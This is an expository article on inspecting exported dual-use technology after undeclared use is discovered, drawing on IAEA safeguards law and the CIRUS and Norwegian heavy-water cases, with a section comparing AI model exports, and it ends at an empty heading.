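# Late inspection of exported dual-use technology after discovery of undeclared use

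## What a late inspection is and what it has to establish

A late inspection is an inspection of exported technology that begins, or first becomes serious, after somebody discovers or credibly reports that the recipient used it in a way it had promised not to. In the usual case, a government or company sells something sensitive abroad, such as a reactor or a machine tool, and the buyer signs a promise about its use. For years nobody checks, or somebody makes a short visit and finds no problem. Then a former employee talks to a newspaper, an intelligence service passes on a photograph, or the buyer tests a weapon, and the supplier has to find out what it helped to make.

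India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from CIRUS, a reactor that Canada had supplied (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*). India described the device as a peaceful nuclear explosive. At the time, the standard pledge in agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, ruled out use "to further any military purpose", so a government could argue that a peaceful explosion was not military. After the test, the pledge also ruled out the manufacture of any nuclear explosive device.

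Dual-use technology means goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses. It looks much the same in either use, so a supplier who wants to sell for only one of them asks for an end-use pledge, the recipient's promise to use an import only for stated purposes. Undeclared use is use that the recipient was obliged to report or avoid, and hid. It need not involve moving the import. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives the example of an operator who puts undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor, leaves it there until some of it has turned into plutonium, and takes it out again. The declared fuel rods can all stay in place while this happens.

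Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and surveillance used to check whether a recipient keeps a use pledge. Supplier states started them after governments failed in 1946 to agree on an international body to control nuclear energy. The suppliers began asking their customers to declare that imports were for peaceful use, and some sent their own inspectors. Later those inspectors kept accounts of nuclear material and took samples home for analysis. The IAEA, founded in 1957, gradually took over the work, beginning in 1959 with a Japanese research reactor that ran on Canadian uranium. Its early agreements mostly provided for item-specific safeguards, which cover only a named import and what it produces. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in the country.

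Ordinary safeguards begin before the equipment starts operating. Inspectors review the design, agree with the operator on which records it will keep, and count the material as it arrives. A late inspector has to work without some or all of this.

### Past use, present holdings, future use

A demand to "send in the inspectors" can mean three jobs: finding out what the recipient did with the technology, establishing what it holds now, and verifying what it does from now on. People tend to treat these as one job, and a recipient can gain a good deal by offering one as if it were another.

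Present holdings are the easiest to establish if inspectors have access. Inspectors count, weigh and take samples, and they can measure a tank as accurately today as they could have twenty years ago. Exporting governments do a simpler version for ordinary goods, called an end-use check, in which officials visit to see whether a delivery is where it should be and whether the customer is using it as promised. But inspectors can measure only in the places they know about and can enter.

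Monitoring future use requires seals, cameras, return visits and a recipient who continues to tolerate them. Starting late does little harm here, because the record begins when the inspectors install their equipment and is no worse for beginning late.

Inspectors cannot measure past use directly, so they have to infer it from surviving evidence such as logbooks, shipping papers, residues in pipes, and the memories of people who worked at the site. The party under suspicion holds most of this evidence and has had years to alter or remove it. The usual methods of concealment listed by the IAEA include understating production, overstating shipments, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. Concealment may begin before any material goes missing.

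In routine inspections, inspectors guard against this by maintaining continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where an item has been and in what state. If the seal on a drum is intact, they do not need to measure its contents again. Once the record breaks, as it has with Iran's enriched uranium, a new measurement establishes the current amount but not what happened during the gap.

The damage to the past also spreads into the present. To know whether anything is missing, an inspector has to know how much there ought to be, and for that the IAEA uses a material balance, a comparison of what should be present, given receipts and removals, with what is measured:

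material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Inspectors who have been present from the start can verify every term in the material balance. A late inspector can measure the closing stock but has to take most of the other terms from the recipient's own books. The supplier's shipping records help with only part of one term, the quantity delivered. They don't show what the recipient made afterwards, which is usually the main concern.

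Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, points out that inspectors are unlikely to find a bomb. Comprehensive safeguards were therefore designed to detect diversion, meaning use for a prohibited purpose, either for nuclear weapons "or for purposes unknown". The inspector does not have to show where missing material ended up. Carlson adds that not knowing where it went is not enough to establish diversion. The evidence should make diversion more likely than not, and the IAEA has to seriously consider any reasonable explanation the state offers. The IAEA's glossary includes unknown purposes in its definition of diversion for comprehensive agreements, but its definition for item-specific agreements covers only weapons and other military purposes. A supplier who relies on a pledge about a single shipment may therefore have to prove more than an inspector whose rights cover a whole country.

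### Correctness and completeness

An inspector can test any declaration by the recipient for correctness, which is whether its contents are true, and for completeness, which is whether the recipient declared everything.

In an invented case, a firm imports one precision milling machine and pledges to make only pump housings with it. For the first year it declares 500 housings, at four hours of machining each. An inspector traces all 500, and they match the drawings. The declaration is correct, but it is complete only if the machine made nothing else, and checking the housings cannot show that. So the inspector reads the machine's hour counter, which stands at 2,600. The housings account for 2,000 hours. The other 600 might have gone to test runs and scrap, or to forty missile parts at fifteen hours each.

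The inspector found the gap by using a number the firm had not declared, as completeness checks generally do. Now suppose the inspector arrives eight years later, after a mechanic has replaced the counter during an overhaul and the night-shift operator has retired. The inspector can still trace a fair number of the pump housings, but the best evidence about the 600 hours is gone.

For its first decades the IAEA concentrated on correctness. Its staff knew that a state might run a wholly separate secret programme. According to Carlson and colleagues, however, the staff expected that inspectors could not detect such a programme with the methods of the day, and thought governments would never let inspectors roam their territory in search of hidden plants. Iraq had comprehensive safeguards throughout the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found undeclared enrichment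 work, reprocessing experiments and a weapon design under development. The earlier inspections had missed the programme because it had no obvious links to the sites Iraq had declared.

Since then the IAEA has treated checking that declarations are complete as part of its job. According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, its analysts compare a state's declarations with scientific papers, operators' publications, government documents and a small amount of information volunteered by other states and organisations, then raise any discrepancies with the state. This cannot work for some states with little or no nuclear material, which still have an old form of agreement that excuses them from filing an initial report and admitting inspectors. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, from Nuclear Engineering International, reports that the IAEA no longer draws any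 conclusion about such states.

A claim of completeness is a claim that nothing else exists, which evidence can make more credible but never prove. The IAEA has warned that nobody can deal with this problem effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state. That condition is hard to meet in a late inspection, because the state has just been caught hiding something.

A supplier's one advantage is that it has to investigate only the export and everything the recipient made with it, not the rest of the country's industry. The advantage shrinks if the recipient has similar equipment from elsewhere, because the inspector then has to work out which machine made what.

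### Heavy water and plutonium

Several of the nuclear cases depend on some basic physics. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. A reactor runs by splitting uranium-235 atoms with neutrons. Each split releases two or three more neutrons, and on average one of them splits another atom. Slow neutrons do this better than fast ones, so most reactors contain a substance that slows them down, called a moderator. Ordinary water works as a moderator, but it also absorbs so many neutrons that the reactor needs enriched fuel. Enrichment, which few countries can do, raises the share of uranium-235 to 3–5% for these reactors.

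A reactor that uses heavy water can run on natural uranium. Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen that absorbs far fewer neutrons than ordinary hydrogen. It is hard to make because natural water contains only about 150 parts per million of deuterium, and a reactor needs heavy water that is more than 99.5% pure. Countries have therefore wanted to import it.

Any uranium-fuelled reactor makes plutonium as it runs. A uranium-238 atom captures a neutron and then decays in two steps:

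uranium-238 + neutron → uranium-239 → neptunium-239 → plutonium-239

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Nuclear 101* rates natural-uranium reactors among the most serious plutonium risks because they produce a lot of plutonium of a quality suited to weapons. The plutonium remains in highly radioactive spent fuel until the operator reprocesses it by chopping up the fuel rods, dissolving them in hot acid and separating the plutonium chemically. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) stresses how many installations the whole route takes. A supplier of heavy water or of a reactor has therefore usually provided only one part of the route and may know little about the rest.

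The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb, and NTI assumes 5 kilograms for a first, fairly crude weapon. The IAEA estimates that a state with the necessary plants ready needs one to three months to turn the plutonium in spent fuel into metal bomb parts. Routine inspections aim to detect missing spent fuel within three months, but a late inspection may start decades after the fuel left the reactor.

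Checking how much heavy water is present today may reveal little about how it was used in the past. A reactor does not consume heavy water, so apart from small losses, the same stock stays in use for many years. A supplier such as Norway, which sold heavy water to Israel, could in principle find every litre present and learn almost nothing about how much plutonium the reactor had made in the meantime. Heavy water is also not legally classed as nuclear material. Comprehensive safeguards account for uranium, plutonium and thorium, so an exporter that wants inspectors to account for heavy water needs an item-specific agreement.

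### How AI capability crosses a border

AI models are unusually broad dual-use goods, since the same model may draft invoices and sort military targets. The most important part of a trained model is its weights, the numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explains that existing export controls can cover a model as "software" or "technology", and can cover even an unlisted model if it is bound for, say, a nuclear weapons programme. The controls generally exempt anything already in the public domain. Most transfers happen over networks, where the authorities have trouble detecting them.

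Capability can travel in four forms, and the supplier's hold after delivery differs a great deal between them.

- **Chips.** The customer buys the processors on which people train and run models. The seller still controls only what the customer goes on needing from it, such as software updates, repairs and the next order.
- **Hosted access.** The customer uses a model over a network while the supplier keeps the weights. The supplier still controls the model, the account and whatever records of use it chose to keep.
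- **Weights installed at the customer's site.** The customer runs a copy on its own machines. The supplier still controls the release of newer versions and any technical locks it built in, for as long as the locks hold.
- **Open-weight release.** Anyone may download the weights. The developer still controls its future releases and a licence that it can try to enforce in court, but it cannot call back the copies.

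The nuclear comparison is imperfect, first because a file of weights can be copied. Taking heavy water from a tank leaves less in the tank, but copying the file leaves the original unchanged, so inspectors cannot tell from a count of what is present whether copies have gone elsewhere. Hosted access also differs from the nuclear case, but in a way that helps the supplier, because much of the evidence about past use can be on the supplier's own computers.

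Nuclear and AI exports also differ in the pledge the customer makes. Nuclear exporters can point to a treaty that names the forbidden use, but SIPRI finds no comparable agreement on which military and security uses of AI, outside nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, call for especially strict control. So for most other uses, whether a customer has misused a model will depend on what the contract or export licence said, and if the pledge is vague, an inspector has nothing definite to test.

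In all these cases, the work follows a natural order. The supplier first needs a legal right to inspect, which it may have neglected to secure at the time of sale. It then needs actual access, which a recipient can refuse whatever the law says. Once inspectors have access, they can reconstruct past use, and only after that can anyone judge whether the answers are good enough to close the case. Monitoring of the remaining goods can begin earlier, and often should, since every month without it adds to the period that has to be explained. With AI, it makes sense to start with models on the supplier's own computers, where access is easiest, and then inspect copies installed abroad. The gaps found along the way show what the next supplier should write into its export terms.

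## Finding a legal right to inspect after the export

A pledge about use does not by itself give anyone the right to inspect. India promised Canada in 1956 that it would use a Canadian reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement included no inspections. A supplier that learns of undeclared use therefore has to find a document already in force that lets someone inspect. If none exists, the supplier has to negotiate a new one or persuade the UN Security Council to impose inspections.

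An official would normally look in six places, starting with the supplier's own files.

| Source of the right | What it reaches | Who can invoke it | Does it cover past use? | Does it outlast the agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale contract or intergovernmental agreement | Whatever it names | The supplier | Only if it gives access to records or old material | Only if it says so |
| Item-specific safeguards | Named items and the nuclear material made in or with them | The IAEA | Mostly from the date the agreement took effect | Only if it says so |
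| Comprehensive safeguards | All nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities | The IAEA | Yes, as far as the IAEA needs it to test the declarations | No |
| Additional Protocol | More places and more information | The IAEA | Indirectly, through documents and traces | No, since it supplements a safeguards agreement |
| Security Council resolution | Whatever the Council orders | The inspectors the Council names | Yes, if the Council says so | It runs until the Council ends it |
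| Fresh consent | Whatever the recipient now accepts | Whoever the new agreement names | Yes, if the recipient agrees | As the new agreement provides |

In three of the six rows, the IAEA holds the right to inspect. The supplier can give the IAEA its information and ask for an inspection, but it can't order one and may not learn the result. The IAEA's standard rules forbid it to share inspectors' findings with other states, except in limited reports to its Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees it. These rules are in INFCIRC/66 for item-specific safeguards and INFCIRC/153 for comprehensive ones. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints both.

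### Canada, India and the CIRUS reactor

On 28 April 1956 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor of its NRX type, later called CIRUS, as aid under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth development programme. According to Nonpro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), India would supply the site, labour and local materials, while Canada would pay the external costs of design and manufacture and train the staff. India would use the reactor for peaceful purposes only. The fuel would come from Canada or India, on terms the two governments would settle before the reactor was ready.

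The reactor also needed heavy water, which the United States sold. In January 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission approved 11 short tons at $28 a pound, about $616,000, on top of 10 tons it had already authorised. According to its minutes, the contract would require India to use the water in its research reactor programme and not transfer it beyond its jurisdiction. The contract, dated 16 March 1960, went a little further. A telegram from the State Department (1970) quotes the clause, which limited the water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes" but did not mention explosives.

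By early 1960 the reactor was months from starting up, and Canada still had no way to check the fuel. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) describes Canada's attempt to get one. On 6 February the Canadian High Commissioner in New Delhi sent Prime Minister Nehru a letter offering up to 100 fuel elements. Under the proposed terms, India would use the Canadian fuel, and any plutonium made from it, only for peaceful purposes. India's atomic energy commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel elements once a year. If Canada asked, India would agree to a joint audit with a jointly written report.

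The audit would cover only plutonium from the Canadian fuel. The letter acknowledged that this plutonium could not be identified, because the reactor would also burn Indian fuel and nobody could tell which fuel elements a given batch had come from. As a substitute, India could choose to sell Canada an equivalent amount at the market price, and Canada had first refusal on any plutonium India did not want, but India could keep all of it.

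A Canadian diplomat showed the letter to a State Department official in Washington, on condition that the official did not keep a copy. The official replied that it meant Canada had no safeguards. The diplomat said off the record that he disagreed with the terms too. The head of Canada's state nuclear company had negotiated the initial agreement with Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, and the Canadian foreign ministry had heard about it only afterwards.

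Canadian inspectors visited CIRUS in June 1968 and were unsettled by data suggesting that India was moving towards a nuclear device, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). This was six years before India's nuclear test, but Canada had no agreed procedure for following up on the warning.

The United States tried to close the gap by stating its interpretation of the contract. On 16 November 1970, it told the Indian Atomic Energy Commission in a formal note that it would not consider the use of CIRUS plutonium in a "peaceful" nuclear explosive to be a peaceful use. India did not accept this interpretation. *Possibility of an Indian Nuclear Test* (Cline, 1972), a February 1972 assessment by the State Department's intelligence bureau, found that neither CIRUS agreement specifically barred such explosions.

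On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing at most 8 kilograms of plutonium. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) confirms that the plutonium came from CIRUS fuel. According to the State Department's record of the meeting, India's foreign secretary told the American chargé d'affaires that the purpose was to keep up with the technology for uses such as mining and earth moving. India maintained that it had broken no agreement with Canada and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not bind it because it had never signed the treaty.

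India had a respectable argument from the text, since both pledges said "peaceful" and neither excluded explosions. Governments at the time did treat peaceful nuclear explosions as a real category. A US-Soviet treaty limiting underground weapons tests left them to a separate agreement, which the Indian press cited in India's favour. The State Department's *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* repeated the American answer that nobody can distinguish the technology of a peaceful nuclear explosive from that of a weapon. That is a very good reason to write "no nuclear explosives of any kind" into a pledge, but a weaker reason to read those words into a pledge that lacks them. The 1970 note did not amend the contract either, though it meant that India could not claim to be surprised.

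*Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a telegram written at the US embassy in New Delhi on the day of the test, reviewed Indian officials' public statements about their nuclear plans. The officials had spoken of studies without saying what India would do, and the telegram found "no dissimulation". The main quarrel was over what India had promised, which an inspector could not have settled by measuring the plutonium.

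The suppliers admitted their mistakes in private. In June 1974 the US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974). That August, American officials still wanted India to clarify whether it had used US heavy water to make the plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) saw a "compelling political need" to raise the question, because silence would undermine the principle behind the 1970 warning. But it advised waiting, because Washington was also seeking assurances about Tarapur, an Indian power station it had helped to build, and did not want CIRUS to complicate those talks.

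Canada suspended nuclear cooperation immediately. Its foreign minister said that trust between the countries had gone, The Statesman recounts, and by February 1975 Canada had cancelled an export permit for nuclear equipment. Canada spent two years seeking stronger safeguards, but the talks failed and it formally ended the relationship in May 1976, according to Martin, writing for a Canadian campaign group. By then CIRUS could run on Indian uranium and already had its heavy water, so Canada had little left to withhold from the reactor, which operated until 2010.

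### Item-specific safeguards and what they follow

INFCIRC/66, which the IAEA adopted in 1965 and extended in 1966 and 1968, is a set of standard terms that bind a state only when it signs an agreement that includes them. If the goods move under a deal between two governments, both have to ask the IAEA to take over the checking, and the recipient then has to sign with the IAEA as well. Canada and the United States arranged this for Rajasthan and Tarapur, the power stations they helped India build under agreements of 1963, but had not done so for CIRUS.

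Where such an agreement exists, safeguards also cover what the import is used to produce. Suppose a country imports a reactor under safeguards and fuels it with its own uranium. The plutonium in the spent fuel falls under safeguards because it comes from a safeguarded reactor. If the country then loads that plutonium into a second reactor that it built itself, the new plutonium made there also falls under safeguards, because safeguarded material helped to produce it.

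Under INFCIRC/66, if safeguarded material supplies less than 30% of the fissionable atoms in a second reactor, safeguards cover only the matching share of the new plutonium. At 20%, they cover 2 kilograms out of every 10, and at 30% or more they cover all 10. These rules would have covered all the plutonium from CIRUS because of the reactor it came from, even though the fuel was mixed. Nobody would have had to work out how much came from Canadian fuel and how much from Indian fuel.

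Heavy water is not legally nuclear material, so a supplier has to name it in the agreement and state the consequence, for instance that safeguards apply to all plutonium made in any reactor that uses it. A supplier can also keep an inspection right for itself, as Norway did when it sold heavy water to Israel in 1959.

INFCIRC/66 also has a power that seems suited to late inspections. The IAEA may carry out a special inspection if a report gives it reason to, or if "any unforeseen circumstance requires immediate action". It only has to tell the Board afterwards. A credible newspaper story might well count as such a circumstance. But inspectors may visit only safeguarded material and plants, so the clause is of little help if the recipient moved the work elsewhere.

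These rights probably don't reach back to before the recipient's own agreement took effect, unless the agreement expressly says they do. INFCIRC/66 applies to material that "is being or has been" made in a safeguarded plant, which, read literally, could include plutonium that left a reactor before the reactor came under safeguards. The recipient would reply that nothing in the document binds it until its agreement takes effect. Missing records could also limit an inspection, because INFCIRC/66 requires operators to keep them for only two years, and INFCIRC/153 for five. CIRUS had been running for almost fourteen years when India tested its device, so even an inspector with a full right to audit the books might have found that the operator had lawfully thrown most of them away.

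These safeguards can also expire. INFCIRC/66 calls it "desirable" for agreements to continue safeguards on material produced using an import, but it also lists "expiration of the agreement" as one way for safeguards to end. If a supplier signs a fifteen-year agreement with no survival clause, that agreement no longer restricts how the recipient uses the plutonium after fifteen years.

Suppliers have two main protections against this. The first is a right of return, which lets the supplier demand its goods back after a breach. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), by the former head of IAEA safeguards Olli Heinonen, describes a version of this right in the Agency's statute. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to the UN. If the state doesn't fully correct it within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance and call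 for the return of materials and equipment. A country can ship heavy water back in drums, but it can hardly return a reactor that has run for a decade, and the plutonium stays behind unless the clause covers that too. Return is best understood as a threat that might make a recipient accept inspection instead.

The second protection is fallback safeguards, a second set of checks that takes over if the first stops. INFCIRC/153 provides for a modest version, in which a state that accepts comprehensive safeguards can have its older item-specific ones suspended while the new agreement is in force. The older safeguards can resume if the comprehensive ones end, provided the old agreement has not expired. A supplier can go further and reserve the right to send its own inspectors if the IAEA's have to leave.

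After the Indian test, the main exporting countries began to agree common guidelines, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, on the terms exporters should demand from customers. Nonpro Archive's *Pages 27-30 from FCO 66912* (2023) summarises a meeting in London on 19 April 1977 at which Canada proposed making the guidelines binding, partly by changing "should" to "shall". But even a binding rule among exporters would give no exporter a right against a customer, so each exporter would still have to put an inspection clause in its own agreement.

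### Comprehensive safeguards and the special inspection

If the recipient belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the supplier may not need its own inspection clause, because comprehensive safeguards apply wherever the material came from. India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the treaty and have only item-specific agreements, so suppliers cannot rely on comprehensive safeguards in three of the countries where they have most wanted them.

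Comprehensive safeguards cover past activities indirectly, through the state's duty to declare the nuclear material it has now. The state's first report lists what it holds on the last day of the month in which the agreement takes effect, including any old plutonium that still exists. To judge whether the list is complete, inspectors have to ask how much plutonium the country's reactors ever made and where it went. The IAEA's Board has also treated past activities as part of the agency's work. In 1992 it dealt with a report from Romania's new government that the former regime had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium in 1985. In November 2003 it asked the IAEA to confirm that Iran's account of its past and present nuclear activities was correct and complete.

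Some states dispute this reading, saying that the IAEA may follow up signs of undeclared material but may not search for them, or that it gets this power only from the later Additional Protocol. But INFCIRC/153 covers "all" material, and its drafters rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what the state had reported. The Board was also asking for checks on completeness in 1991, six years before it approved the Additional Protocol.

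Routine inspections cover only agreed points in declared plants, so a late inquiry will probably need a special inspection. INFCIRC/153 allows one when the IAEA considers the state's information, including its explanations, inadequate. It then works like this:

1. The IAEA and the state consult at once.
2. The IAEA may visit additional places or see additional information "in agreement with the State".
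3. If they disagree, the state can take the question to the Board, and either side can ask for arbitration.
4. If the Board decides that access is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to grant it without waiting for the dispute to end.
5. If the IAEA still cannot verify that nothing has gone to weapons, the Board may report this to the Security Council.

Inspectors cannot enter against the state's will at any point in the procedure. But a state that refuses faces consequences, as North Korea did when it turned down a special inspection in 1993, and the procedure gives the Board grounds to act without proof of diversion. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, which can take a long time.

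The IAEA can use a special inspection to visit places where it does not expect to find nuclear material. Waste can show whether someone once separated plutonium, even if the plutonium is gone. This access is probably the most useful feature of INFCIRC/153 for a late inspection, since a place where someone misused the import may be empty by the time anyone asks to see it.

Comprehensive safeguards can be narrower than the pledge given to a supplier. They are designed to detect the use of nuclear material in explosives, and they let a state withdraw material for other military uses, such as submarine fuel, after making arrangements with the IAEA. The state must make clear that this breaks no earlier promise of peaceful use. A supplier who sold a reactor for "peaceful purposes only" may therefore have a complaint when the IAEA has none, and would need its own right of inspection to pursue it.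 The safeguards agreement also lasts only while the state remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The Additional Protocol and the Security Council

The Additional Protocol is an agreement that a state can choose to add to its safeguards agreement. The Board approved the model text in 1997, in response to the discoveries in Iraq. UNIDIR says the protocol adds access to every part of the nuclear fuel cycle, from mines to waste, and information about research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask for much of this routinely, without the accusation that a special inspection always carries.

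Joining the protocol is voluntary, which is a problem for late inspections. Eight countries had come before the Board over breaches of their safeguards obligations by 2020, and none had a protocol in force at the time. Governments with something to hide would be expected to stay out, so this doesn't prove that the protocol deters cheating. But a supplier shouldn't count on a protocol being in force in the countries where it would need one.

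The Security Council can order inspections without the state's consent, as it did in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. A resolution can cover past use, name new inspectors and give them access to any site in the country. But any of the five permanent members can block it, and a supplier has no right to a resolution however good its evidence. The IAEA Board does not always seek a resolution. It sent the Romanian case to the Council "for information purposes" only, because the new government was already cooperating.

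### Can a right come after the fact?

In April 1960, three days after showing the letter about CIRUS fuel to a State Department official, the Canadian diplomat went back to him to defend it. He said Canada could not put safeguards into the supplementary agreement because the original agreement of 1956 had contained none. This is the simplest form of the usual objection to a late inspection, that the supplier cannot add new terms when the recipient has kept to the ones it accepted.

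The official didn't accept it. He said that when the United States amended an agreement or sold fuel under one and found safeguards missing, it tried to get them added then. He saw no reason Canada couldn't do the same.

The diplomat then gave what sounds like the real explanation. Canada feared that India would otherwise finish the reactor alone and load it with Indian fuel. The reactor might then work badly and embarrass Canada, whose name was on it. Canada could legally have asked for more, but it settled for less because it needed the deal too.

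The objection is correct that a new pledge cannot turn an old use into a breach, since lawyers generally presume that an agreement does not govern what was over before it took effect. If India could lawfully explode CIRUS plutonium in 1974, no later agreement could have made the explosion unlawful. But inspecting an old use is different from declaring it a breach. A right to enter a building next month and read logbooks from 1965 takes effect next month, so it isn't retroactive in any sense that should trouble a lawyer, provided that the state agrees to it or the Security Council imposes it.

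South Africa, for example, accepted comprehensive safeguards only in 1991, after many years of nuclear work outside them. That September, the IAEA's member states asked for checks on whether South Africa's inventory was correct and complete, which meant going back over production from years before the agreement. The country's consent was enough to make these checks lawful. But consent can't restore missing evidence, since nobody had a duty to the IAEA to keep records during those years.

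A recipient that does not consent to inspection when accused may do so in exchange for renewed supply, but only if it wants what the supplier offers. Between 1974 and 1976 Canada offered India little beyond continuing projects already under way, and India refused the stronger terms. More than thirty years later India wanted to buy reactors and uranium on the world market. It signed a new safeguards agreement with the IAEA on 2 February 2009, covering listed items, and this time the pledge ruled out "any nuclear explosive device" as well as military use. Supply agreements followed with Russia, Canada, Argentina and Kazakhstan, according to a list from India's Department of Atomic Energy. Canada signed on 27 June 2010 and later agreed to sell India uranium.

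For the items on the list, the new pledge settled the old argument about peaceful explosions. India instead shut down the CIRUS reactor permanently under a commitment to the United States, as the director of the research centre that ran it told the Deccan Herald. The shutdown stopped the reactor from making more plutonium but did not account for the plutonium it had made since 1960.

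## Getting access when the recipient resists

Unlike Canada at CIRUS, Norway had a written right to inspect. Israel granted that right in 1959, when it bought 20 tonnes of heavy water from Norway and promised to use the water only for peaceful purposes. Norwegian officials looked at the water once, in 1961, and didn't ask to see it again until 1987. After three years of argument, Israel agreed to sell back 10.5 tonnes rather than let anyone inspect.

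The United States had no right to enter Dimona, the desert site where Israel used the heavy water. American scientists still visited it eight or nine times in the 1960s, and came away reassured while Israel was building its first nuclear weapons.

### The sale

Israel wanted heavy water for a reactor that France was secretly helping it build. According to Cohen and Burr (2015), in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, the chairman of Israel's atomic energy commission, David Bergmann, hoped to get 20 tonnes cheaply and, if possible, without safeguards. The United States would sell only under strict safeguards because a reactor of that type could make plutonium, so Israel turned to Norway.

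The seller was Noratom, a new company that promoted Norwegian nuclear exports. Gunnar Randers, who ran Norway's Institute for Atomic Energy, was keen on the deal. In August 1957 he told Noratom's director that Israel needed the heavy water for a 40-megawatt "production reactor".

The Norwegian Foreign Ministry insisted on safeguards. Israel disliked the ministry's draft and invited Randers and his wife to visit. According to Forland (1997), in *Norway's Nuclear Odyssey*, their hosts took them to dinners and sightseeing but did not mention the agreement until Randers raised it. The talks that followed produced a compromise in which Israel guaranteed peaceful use, Norway could verify this, and the IAEA might take over the checking later. But Israel refused to let Norwegians check the water inside the plant, and Norway accepted that it could only confirm that the water existed outside the reactor.

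Forland calls this a serious loophole. A heavy-water reactor holds its water in a tank around the fuel, so once Israel had filled the tank, Norway could not inspect the water there. But she adds that the arrangement went further than the IAEA's statute required. Britain, which was also involved in the deal, asked for no safeguards.

The two governments exchanged documents on 25 February 1959 and kept them secret. Norsk Hydro, the Norwegian firm that made the heavy water, feared for its fertiliser business in Egypt if the Arab world found out. Noratom therefore bought back 20 tonnes it had sold to Britain and shipped them from there to Israel, which avoided the need for a Norwegian export licence. In June a Norwegian official, Olaf Solli, described the deal in confidence to an American counterpart. *Memorandum of Conversation with Norwegian Foreign Ministry* (Fullerton, 1959), the American's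 note, records Solli's statement that Norway could end the agreement and the sale if Israel broke the safeguards article. The note then got lost at the middle levels of the US government. Senior officials first saw it in December 1960, after they had learned about Dimona from other sources.

The secrecy also meant that no newspaper or opposition party could press Norway to use its right to inspect. The officials who looked at the water in 1961 saw it unused, because the reactor did not start until 1963. In 1970 Israel bought one more tonne on the same terms.

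### Three years of asking

In autumn 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who had worked at Dimona for eight years, gave London's *Sunday Times* almost 60 photographs and a description of an underground plutonium factory. On 10 November the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, an American research and advocacy group, published a study saying that the Dimona reactor was running on Norwegian heavy water and that Norway had a right to inspect it.

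The group's director, a law professor named Gary Milhollin, campaigned on the issue until 1990. He wrote for Norwegian newspapers, helped television producers and briefed members of parliament. Much of the detailed chronology comes from a talk he gave, which the Wisconsin Project published as *Israeli A-Bombs and Norwegian Heavy Water*. In it, he gives the campaign most of the credit for what happened.

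The Foreign Ministry first replied that, as far as it knew, Israel was using the water peacefully. In February 1987, a week after an hour-long radio documentary on the subject, the government said it would informally ask Israel to admit the IAEA. Shimon Peres, Israel's foreign minister, rejected the request in April when he met Norway's prime minister at a conference in Rome. JTA's *Israel Rejects Request That It Clarify for the Iaea the Use It* (1987) reports that Israel gave two reasons. It said that tracing the use of any one consignment of heavy water was technically "impossible" because it had received several over the years, and that the IAEA was "unobjective".

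Norway formally demanded an IAEA inspection at the end of September, and Israel refused. In October a Norwegian technical team travelled to Israel but could not carry out an inspection. The ministry continued talks with Israel. Its spokesman, Per Paust, said in January 1988 that Israel's response had "not been entirely negative", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Norway to Query Israel on Possible Atomic Diversion*.

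Israel offered a compromise that April, but Milhollin's two accounts of it give different amounts. *A Heavy Water Whitewash* (1988), which he wrote at the time for the Oslo newspaper Arbeiderbladet, says Israel would set aside 20 tonnes of heavy water for inspection or sell 20 tonnes back. In his later talk, he says Israel offered to let about nine tonnes be inspected, which it described as all that remained. In both versions, Israel would not guarantee that the water was Norwegian or account for any plutonium.

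The offer had some value, because water kept in drums under regular inspection could not also be used in a reactor, as Milhollin himself had pointed out the year before. But the inspections would have revealed little about the previous 25 years. Inspectors could not have told just by looking at the drums whether the water had ever been in a reactor. They would have had to test it for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that builds up in heavy water during use.

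Israeli and Norwegian officials initialled the compromise in June. Several Norwegian members of parliament attacked it, and the foreign minister promised not to approve it without the consent of the foreign relations committee. The committee's chairman, Kåre Willoch, then announced that Norway could not give up its right "to find out what happened in the past", and the compromise failed.

In November 1988, after a television documentary based on Milhollin's work, Norway permanently ended its heavy water exports. The inspection dispute continued until April 1990, when Israel agreed to sell back 10.5 tonnes, which it said was all that remained after operating losses. Theo Koritzinsky, leader of Norway's Socialist Left party, acknowledged that nobody could be sure the returned water would be Norwegian, but called the deal "the next best solution".

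### What Norway was entitled to see

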